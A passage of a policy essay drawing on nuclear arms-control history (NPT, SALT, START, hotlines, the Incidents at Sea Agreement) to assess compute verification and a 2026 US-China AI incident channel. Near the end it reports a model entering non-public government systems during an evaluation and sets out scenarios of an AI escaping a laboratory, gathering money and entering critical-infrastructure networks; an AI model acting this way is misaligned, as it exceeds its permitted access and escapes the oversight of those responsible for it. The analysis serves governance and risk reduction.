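India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has long denounced it as "nuclear apartheid". Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would also divide the world into haves and have-nots, and think this is probably unavoidable. The charge also applies to Chips for Peace, because the United States and its allies would write the rules and decide who gets the chips. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could see a plan like Chips for Peace much as the Soviet Union saw Baruch's.

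Defenders of limiting the number of developers can answer that AI is already concentrated in a few countries and companies without any treaty, and that fewer developers means fewer chances for a reckless one to cause a disaster. An agreement might also guarantee poorer states a share of the benefits, which could persuade some of them not to enter the race. This defence is reasonable, but excluded states have good reason to distrust promises about the future. More than half a century after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, all five recognised nuclear states still have their weapons. Excluded states would be wise to ask for access, money or a vote on the rules from the start.

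A club also needs a rule for who belongs to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so India, which first tested one in 1974, does not qualify. If governments announced a similar cut-off date for advanced AI while still negotiating, every country close to the threshold would have a reason to hurry to reach it.

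## Missile treaties and what could be verified about AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty limited which countries could have nuclear weapons, while separate treaties limited the missiles and bombers of the two superpowers. The superpower treaties are a closer precedent for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because each party had to check on a rival about as strong as itself.

Schelling and Halperin argued that arms control should make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for, but these aims can conflict. A missile shield could save millions of lives in a war, but it could also make war more likely if the other side doubted it could retaliate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 put making war less likely ahead of making it less destructive. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, later reduced to one, with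 no more than 100 interceptors at each site. It also saved both countries the cost of building a shield and enough missiles to overwhelm the other's.

### What the treaties counted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the ABM Treaty and a freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. Negotiators chose limits that each side could verify the other was keeping, and as verification improved, they could limit more.

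| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Silos and submarine tubes for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national intelligence |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Defensive sites, interceptors and large radars | The same |
| INF Treaty (1987) | A ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchanges, witnessed destruction, 13 years of inspections |
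| START (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers, and 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections, shared data from missile tests |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads | Satellites, data exchanges twice a year, up to 18 inspections a year |

SALT I counted launchers because a satellite could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside it. A silo therefore counted once whether its missile carried one warhead or ten, and both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. This made a first strike more tempting. If each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, an attacker with one warhead per missile would need 200 missiles, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 20. Limiting what is easy to check can therefore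 push competition into something more dangerous that the treaty doesn't count.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, partly closed this gap with a counting rule. If either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several. Radars and listening posts could observe the tests, so neither side had to inspect the other's silos.

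The ABM Treaty limited large radars for a similar reason. A country could build interceptors quickly and in secret, but the radars to guide them took years to build and were impossible to hide. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside the Soviet Union, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation six years later.

A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit. A photograph of one missile of a banned type proves a violation, whereas a country allowed 700 missiles can say that the one in the photograph is among them.

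### How inspectors counted warheads

During some New START inspections, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host exposed the front of the missile but kept covers over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, a single check would find a violation 10 per cent of the time. But ten checks in a year would find at least one violation 65 per cent of the time, and thirty checks over three years would do so 96 per cent of the time.

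Fujimoto and Benz describe a harder problem under the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads instead of one. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. This method revealed little else about the missile and hardly disrupted the base.

### Why the superpowers let inspectors in

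For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union regarded inspection as spying. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but military missiles and space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting their missiles in hardened silos while still launching spacecraft from open pads, and American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections, which made SALT possible.

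Inspections came with the INF Treaty, after Mikhail Gorbachev decided that the Soviet Union could accept them. The United States had demanded very broad inspection rights, but retreated from some of those demands once it considered having Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Both governments worried that inspectors would observe other weapons, so the treaty ended inspections after 13 years and left each side to rely on its own intelligence. When the United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and Russia denied it, there were no inspectors to settle the question, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

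The two sides also accepted intrusive verification because the treaties protected the secrets that mattered most for retaliation. They counted the tubes on missile submarines, for example, but navies never had to reveal where the submarines were at sea. A government with a second-strike capability can safely show a rival how many missiles it has, since the rival still cannot destroy them all. Each government also received the same kind of information about its rival that it disclosed about itself.

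### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. President Putin had offered to keep observing the central limits if the United States did the same, but President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump promised "a better agreement" and wanted China to join it (Averre, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026).

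*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast from that week, discusses a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Gennady Gatilov, a Russian envoy, had already said that the United States was ready to use its "upload" capacity, the room on existing missiles for more warheads (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). Gatilov had an interest in blaming Washington, but both countries have this capacity, and satellites cannot detect whether either is using it.

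On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable. Trump said China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 weapons in return for an end to China's build-up. Xi did not repeat China's usual position that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a small opening for talks.

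A treaty among three countries is harder to design than one between two. With a limit of 1,500 warheads each, any one country could still face 3,000 if the other two acted together. The Arms Control Association suggests starting with a freeze, in which the five recognised nuclear states would stop enlarging their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check most of a freeze on missiles and bombers, but without inspections like New START's, nobody could check the promise about warheads with much confidence.

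### Transparency against security

An inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an attacker. A verified agreement is possible only if inspectors can detect a violation without seeing more than a government can safely show. Covers on New START warheads limited what inspectors learned but still let them verify compliance. SALT avoided the problem by limiting what each side could already see from space.

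Two political scientists, Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain how technology affects both sides of this inequality. Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more an inspector must see, which raises d. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector of a widely used technology will learn about many other things along the way, so governments can safely show less, which lowers s. Their examples fall into four groups:

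| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with a mix of checks | Warships, aircraft, tanks: limits checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, modern drones, anti-satellite weapons: no agreed limits |

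They call the last group the "dead zone", where inspectors would have to see a great deal and governments can safely reveal very little. Nuclear material falls outside it because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that international inspectors might steal commercial nuclear secrets for the Soviet Union, but Moscow would have learned almost nothing about West Germany's army from the inspections.

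Anti-satellite weapons show how the dead zone can prevent an agreement even when negotiators want one. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted to treat the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. By 1984 the Reagan administration was arguing that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would expose sensitive military and civilian information. The two governments signed SALT II in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were stalling, so bad relations alone don't explain the failure.

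Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. But AI is spreading into so many weapons and products that such access could expose secrets far outside what the agreement covers. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect the problem to remain even after it becomes clearer what AI can do.

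Their data support this less directly than the anti-satellite case does. They studied 24 weapons technologies but deliberately left out those that only improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth, because states have little reason to limit these and including them would have made the theory look better than it is. They describe AI as largely this kind of technology, so applying the theory to AI goes beyond the cases they tested. One of the five technologies in the dead zone, motor vehicles, is weak evidence because governments hardly tried to limit them. The only agreement in the group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification, as the theory predicts.

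### A cartel of states and companies

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe look for a way out of the dead zone. They observe that the difference between missile silos and launch pads came from deployment decisions that governments had made for other reasons. Governments could make similar decisions about AI, so that military systems remain recognisable even if the underlying technology is the same.

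They propose a cartel of the leading AI states and companies that would agree on such differences. Military AI might have to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware, or show its reasoning in a form that auditors could follow. Members would audit each other's systems and make compliance a condition of supplying military AI to allies. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

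The cartel would need companies to join, and the chapter gives three reasons they might. Customers may pay more for certified products, as some do for certified timber. Companies may also fear losing markets if they stay out. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion could have cost them $600 million a year. Finally, governments can reduce the cost of compliance, as they do in the diamond trade, where customs officers check certificates.

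A watermark would identify a marked system as military, but a government that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off, and auditors would still have to examine systems that look civilian to find out whether they are military. The proposal works better for weapons that already look military, such as cruise missiles, than for software that could run anywhere. It also explicitly depends on no state gaining an overwhelming advantage by reaching AGI first, so it has little to offer governments whose main fear is a rival's superintelligence.

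### The case for counting chips

An agreement that limits all very large training runs, whatever their purpose, need not distinguish military from civilian AI. Such a limit resembles a 1946 proposal to let only an international authority refine uranium. It would remove much of the first half of the dead-zone problem, because inspectors would have to measure the size of a training run but not guess how its owner meant to use the model.

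Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that compute suits such rules because large data centres are detectable, governments can deny chips to those who break the rules, chips and their operations can be counted, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. At the time, Nvidia designed most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features. Hatz finds several proposals that treat chips as the equivalent of nuclear material.

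Vaynman and Volpe write that AI lacks such choke points. They point to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. But DeepSeek trained its best-known models on thousands of Nvidia chips, which suggests that the controls came late or let chips through rather than that chips don't matter. Export controls are also harder than verification, because they are meant to stop an unwilling rival from getting chips at all, while under a treaty China would have agreed to declare its chips. It would also have to declare the chips its own manufacturers make, and as those chips improve, a system that monitored only Western suppliers would miss more.

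In 2023 Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification for lessons about AI. He concluded that, with enough preparation, verification for AI that relies on thousands of specialised chips could be no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators had overcome. That preparation includes developing ways to check chips without exposing trade secrets, and building a partial verification system that governments could quickly extend once they had the political will. In 2025 Baker and colleagues described six largely independent verification methods. Some use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, including whistleblowers. Several of the necessary technologies did not yet exist or had not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

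Fujimoto and Benz are more pessimistic because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but nobody has a comparable way of detecting a harmful AI system in advance. Their objection applies to agreements about what a model can do or might intend. Inspectors could physically measure the number of operations in a training run, although that number is only an approximate guide to the danger.

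### One inspection, step by step

Suppose two countries agree that nobody will use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. One of them declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that in practice. The data centre can then perform about 7 × 10²³ operations a day, so a training run using all the chips would reach the limit in about 145 days. A shorter run would comply with the agreement and a longer one would breach it, so an inspector cannot confirm compliance from the declared number of chips alone and must also find out what the chips have been doing.

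The inspector would start by confirming that there are 20,000 chips. She could compare a random sample of serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records and check that the centre's electricity use matches the number of chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the centre should use about 28 megawatts. Much higher consumption would suggest undeclared chips.

The inspector would then need a record of what the chips had been used to train. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are training, a short code that changes if the model changes but does not reveal the model. The operator would later hand over a record of each training run, and the inspector would repeat randomly chosen parts of it. If the results did not match the stored fingerprints, the record would be false.

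Random checks can be effective because a large training run uses so much of a data centre's capacity. A run at the limit would use about 40 per cent of this centre's capacity for a year. If each check reliably identified what a chip had been doing at a random moment, ten checks would miss the run only 0.6 per cent of the time. A cheat who spread the run across ten such centres would use only 4 per cent of each. Ten checks at one centre would miss it two-thirds of the time, but ten checks at each of the ten centres would all miss it less than 2 per cent of the time.

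The inspector would also have to make sure that several small runs were not parts of a large one. Each declared run starts from model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and she would need to know where those weights came from. Developers can also hide training among the computation that serves customers. They now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and learn from the results, and most of that work looks like ordinary use.

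All this would involve some of a company's most valuable secrets. The repeated calculations could run on a sealed computer that reports only whether the record is true, but both countries would have to trust that computer. Nuclear experts had the same problem between 1996 and 2002, when the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure plutonium from weapons and display only a pass or a fail. The host feared the equipment would leak secrets, the inspectors feared the host might have rigged it, and the parties never used it. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviews, similarly finds that sharing more complex technologies requires more trust. The British cyber tests of December 2026 are another reason for caution, because a rival's monitoring device could give a capable hacking model a way into the data centre.

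In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification was good enough if it detected a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, monthly inspections would probably be frequent enough. A country that cheated could complete about a fifth of the forbidden training run before the next visit, which would probably leave the other country time to protest, demand a halt or resume its own work.

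### How the check could fail

*Copied weights* could keep a violation out of the inspection record. If someone stole a model from another developer after 9 × 10²⁵ operations of training, this data centre could finish the training in about two weeks, using only a tenth of the permitted operations. The agreement would therefore have to count all the computing that went into a model, including earlier work by other people. Even that would not help if the thief took a finished model, which might need no further training, whereas someone who steals a missile design still has to build the missile. Limits on training therefore depend on good security at every laboratory allowed to train large models.

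*Smuggled chips* could supply undeclared data centres, which inspections of the declared ones would miss. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for seven centres like the one in the example. If manufacturers sold five million such chips a year, losing track of 0.4 per cent of them would be enough for one centre, just as a small measurement error at a large plutonium plant can hide enough material for a bomb.

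A secret data centre would need electricity, cooling, staff and replacement parts, any of which might reveal it. But its 28 megawatts of power would not be unusual for a factory. A run a hundred times larger would be much harder to hide, because completing it in the same time would take two million chips and 2.8 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Verification is therefore most reliable for the largest projects and becomes less reliable as the limit on the size of a run falls.

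*More efficient algorithms* put pressure on governments to lower the limit. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could get the same result with an eighth of the operations, using 2,500 chips and 3.5 megawatts for the same 145 days. If governments lowered the limit to match, inspectors would have to visit many more ordinary businesses, and secret sites would be harder to find. If they kept the limit unchanged, verification would stay manageable, but the agreement would allow increasingly dangerous models.

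Compute verification is therefore probably most useful as a temporary measure. For a few years, it could give rivals reasonable confidence that nobody was conducting a training run far larger than any before, particularly if verification began while the necessary chips were still scarce. A permanent limit on what AI can do would need other checks. Compute verification would also do little to limit AI weapons, since the software that guides a drone may need very little computing power.

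For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreeing on rules for behaviour instead of limits on capabilities. A government can often observe an attack on a satellite or a hospital network even if it could not have verified a ban on the weapon. However, it learns of the violation only after the damage is done. That delay might be tolerable for a limited cyberattack, but it would be dangerous if a rival had lost control of a superintelligence.

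## Hotlines, pledges and the US-China channel for AI incidents

A hotline is much easier to agree on than a verified treaty because governments can set one up without inspecting anything or giving up any weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a confidence-building measure of this kind, a channel for AI incidents, which some commentators likened to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

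### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick private way to reach each other. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to arrive and be translated. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his telegrams to a messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he was withdrawing the missiles, so that the news would reach Kennedy quickly.

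The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in June 1963 and opened their hotline that August. It was a teleprinter link, despite its later nickname, the "red telephone", and ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other, so leaders had an exact text and some time to think. Each side delivered the encryption keys for its own messages through its embassy, which made the messages very hard to forge.

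Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance. Nobody can show that either message prevented a wider war, but the *Liberty* message explained the flights before Soviet commanders had to guess whether the United States was joining the fighting.

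In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The government whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with dangerous behaviour by captains and pilots. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, aiming guns at each other and cutting across each other's paths. In 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

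The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required US and Soviet ships to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. Officers reported incidents through naval attachés, and the two navies met every year to review complaints. By commonly cited American figures, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year after the agreement. Relations between the superpowers were also improving in 1972, which may explain part of the fall. But the navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended that improvement, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success".

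Both navies wanted to sail the high seas freely, so the same rules protected both. They could also see most violations themselves. A captain knew when another ship had pointed its guns at him, and his admiral could raise it, with photographs, at the next meeting.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had much less success in reaching each other during crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for days to take President Clinton's call. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the American ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for about twelve hours. The two defence ministries opened a direct telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to talk to his American counterpart.

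The usual explanation is that Chinese officers cannot say anything until the party leadership has settled on a position. China has also suspended military contacts when relations are bad, as it did after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022. Some Chinese strategists add that a reliable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

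China is open to some crisis communication. In an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), an analyst named Zhao says China typically favours private, direct, bilateral contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation. But the US and Chinese governments may not be worried at the same time.

### What the two governments have agreed on AI

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it was a political statement with no means of verification, and neither side explained what "control" required. An officer who approves a launch based on an AI system's warning would seem to satisfy the commitment.

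At a summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) recounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at the time of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The talks began in September, during trade negotiations in New York, and the state broadcaster CCTV said Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). American and Chinese diplomats had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

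Trump and Xi then announced the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit later that month. The two governments confirmed nearly the same things in September, but their accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
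| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| AI in military decisions, after Shenzhen | Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved | Xi said AI must always remain under human control, with no reported mention of military decisions |

The White House uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American title does not limit the talks to systems far more capable than humans. It also reported that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) still uses "AI". The list also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

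#### What counts as an incident

Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the White House announcement did not include that criterion. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

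In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he also described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority as topics. A week after the speech, it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert.

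Staffing matters because a warning is useful only if it reaches the people who might misread the event. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. Fudan University notes that trade negotiators now coordinate most of the AI talks and have a fairly frequent and stable channel. They may well answer calls more readily than the two armed forces have. But a finance official who received a warning at night would still have to work out which general to tell and reach them.

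#### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks. Xinhua mentioned neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

The next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview, quoted at length in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. The first version would restrict a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, while the other two probably would not. All three cover conventional weapons,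 which the 2024 statement did not. But "involved" is weaker than "control", since an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in those decisions but may not control them. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

By early December, neither government had publicly reported a separate session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri was still discussing in the Chinese magazine Caixin what the two countries should talk about next. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington could count the leaders' conversation there as the promised exchange. Alternatively, officials may have met privately. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

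The American government has also limited what the talks may lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump took the same position in Shenzhen. An incident channel is compatible with that position because it does not restrict either country's AI programme.

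### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Armed forces would share information about deploying systems that use machine learning, so that an accident involving one would be less likely to escalate. He also suggests building on the existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

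The naval model suits drones fairly well. An agreement could set minimum distances, require uncrewed vessels to identify themselves and forbid simulated attacks. Navies could observe most violations from ships and aircraft without inspecting the drones' software, which would avoid the main obstacle to verifying limits on military AI.

Intent would be harder to establish with drones than with crewed ships. After a collision, a naval officer could ask whether the other captain had given an order, but a government can blame a drone's software for a collision the government ordered. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an American drone rammed its ship deliberately. If Washington would report a malfunction after every real malfunction and after half of its deliberate attacks, its message should lower China's estimate to 33 per cent. If the message came with data from the drone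 that Washington could convincingly fake after only one deliberate attack in ten, the estimate should fall to 9 per cent. An agreement that required each side to hand over such data would therefore be much more useful than one that required only a call, though the data might also reveal how the drone works.

The bigger obstacle to safer military encounters is that China and the United States disagree about whether American forces should operate near China's coast at all. The two countries have held maritime safety talks since 1998 and agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years from autumn 2021, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet navy wanted safer encounters, whereas China may want American patrols nearby to feel unsafe. Drones could make this worse, because a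 commander can ram or seize one without killing anyone.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, see more promise in the maritime talks. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain such a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides find it useful. They recommend a standing dialogue on AI incidents along the same lines. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022 and returned to them in 2024, which shows that contact can resume after a breakdown, but the talks were unavailable in between.

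### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods goes beyond a hotline, because each side would be helping the other make its AI safer. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied when the United States gave other nuclear states this kind of help. He found that simple safety technologies are fairly easy to share, but complex ones are hard to share without trust. The recipient of a complex technology needs detailed advice from people who have worked with it, and both sides may have to discuss how their weapons are built.

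The early electronic locks on American warheads were relatively simple. An American official described the idea in a public speech in 1962, partly for the Soviets' benefit, and Soviet engineers could develop their own version without seeing an American warhead. Later locks were built deep into the weapon. When Chinese scientists asked for help with such technology in the 1990s, the United States reportedly refused. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan with fences, sensors and training, but Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

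AI safety methods vary in the same way. A company can publish a test of whether a model obeys an order to stop, and a Chinese laboratory can run it without outside help. A test of whether a model can break into a power grid is more sensitive because it may teach an attacker something. The hardest methods to share would be those that are part of how a company trains its best models, since an engineer could hardly explain them without explaining the training.

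The two governments start with little trust. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and the day after the summit Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Ding's findings support this approach, but they also suggest that the easiest methods to share will be those the other side could largely have worked out for itself.

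### When a company's model causes the incident

A hotline works best when the government that makes the call knows what happened and controls the weapon. Armed forces guard nuclear weapons closely and would normally learn of an accident first. AI incidents can differ on both counts:

| Incident | Who is likely to know first | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident with a nuclear weapon | The armed forces that own it | The same forces, in most cases |
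| Malfunction of a military drone | Its operators, unless they have lost contact | Its operators, or whoever shoots it down |
| Company's model enters a foreign network | The company or the victim | The company, if it still controls the model |
| AI system of unknown origin | The victim | Perhaps nobody, until someone finds the source |

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the network had belonged to the Chinese government, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company and suspected American intelligence. The US government could have corrected them only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it.

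Companies may report incidents too slowly for a hotline to be useful. A 2025 California law gave developers of advanced AI up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. The reports went to California authorities, who do not run the channel to Beijing. China's cybersecurity rules give network operators only hours to report a serious incident, so Beijing might learn of accidents at its companies sooner than Washington would. That might also make Beijing less believable if it said a company had acted without its knowledge.

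A government that knows about an incident may still prefer not to report it. Let A be the harm to the government from admitting the incident, M the harm if its rival discovers the incident and mistakes it for an attack, and t the chance that this happens. If a prompt admission would prevent the misunderstanding, the government should report when t × M is greater than A. With A at 10 and M at 100, it should report if it thinks t is above 10 per cent. This would often favour reporting an intrusion into the rival's network, but not a model's failed attempt to escape from a laboratory, which the rival would probably never hear about. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that have already crossed a border, but not the earlier failures that could have given both countries more warning.

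### When nobody knows the cause

The 1971 agreement partly addresses incidents nobody can explain. It required governments to report "unexplained" incidents because of their possible effects, even if they had not yet found the cause. The United States and China could define an AI incident similarly, for example as any unexplained AI activity that threatens the other country's military networks, power supply or financial system. Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

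A government can also help by describing its own actions, even if it knows nothing else. Johnson did this in 1967 when he told Moscow where American aircraft were going and why. If an AI system of unknown origin disrupted both countries' networks, each could tell the other that it was disconnecting military computers to protect them. Without that explanation, disconnecting them might look like preparation for war.

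A 2024 Lawfare article describes a harder case in which China learns that a private laboratory in a third country has trained a highly capable AI that starts accumulating money and trying to enter systems linked to critical infrastructure. China and the United States might have only minutes to act together. A hotline would let them talk, but neither would own the AI or have authority over the laboratory, so they would also need to know in advance whom to call and which computers they could shut down.

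If the escaped system were American, Washington might need China's help to find copies running on Chinese servers. Under the 1971 US-Soviet agreement, the owner of a nuclear weapon was responsible for making it safe and did not normally have to show it to its rival. Asking China to search for copies of an advanced American model, by contrast, would tell China where to obtain one. China could promise to delete whatever it found, but Washington would have no way to check that it had.
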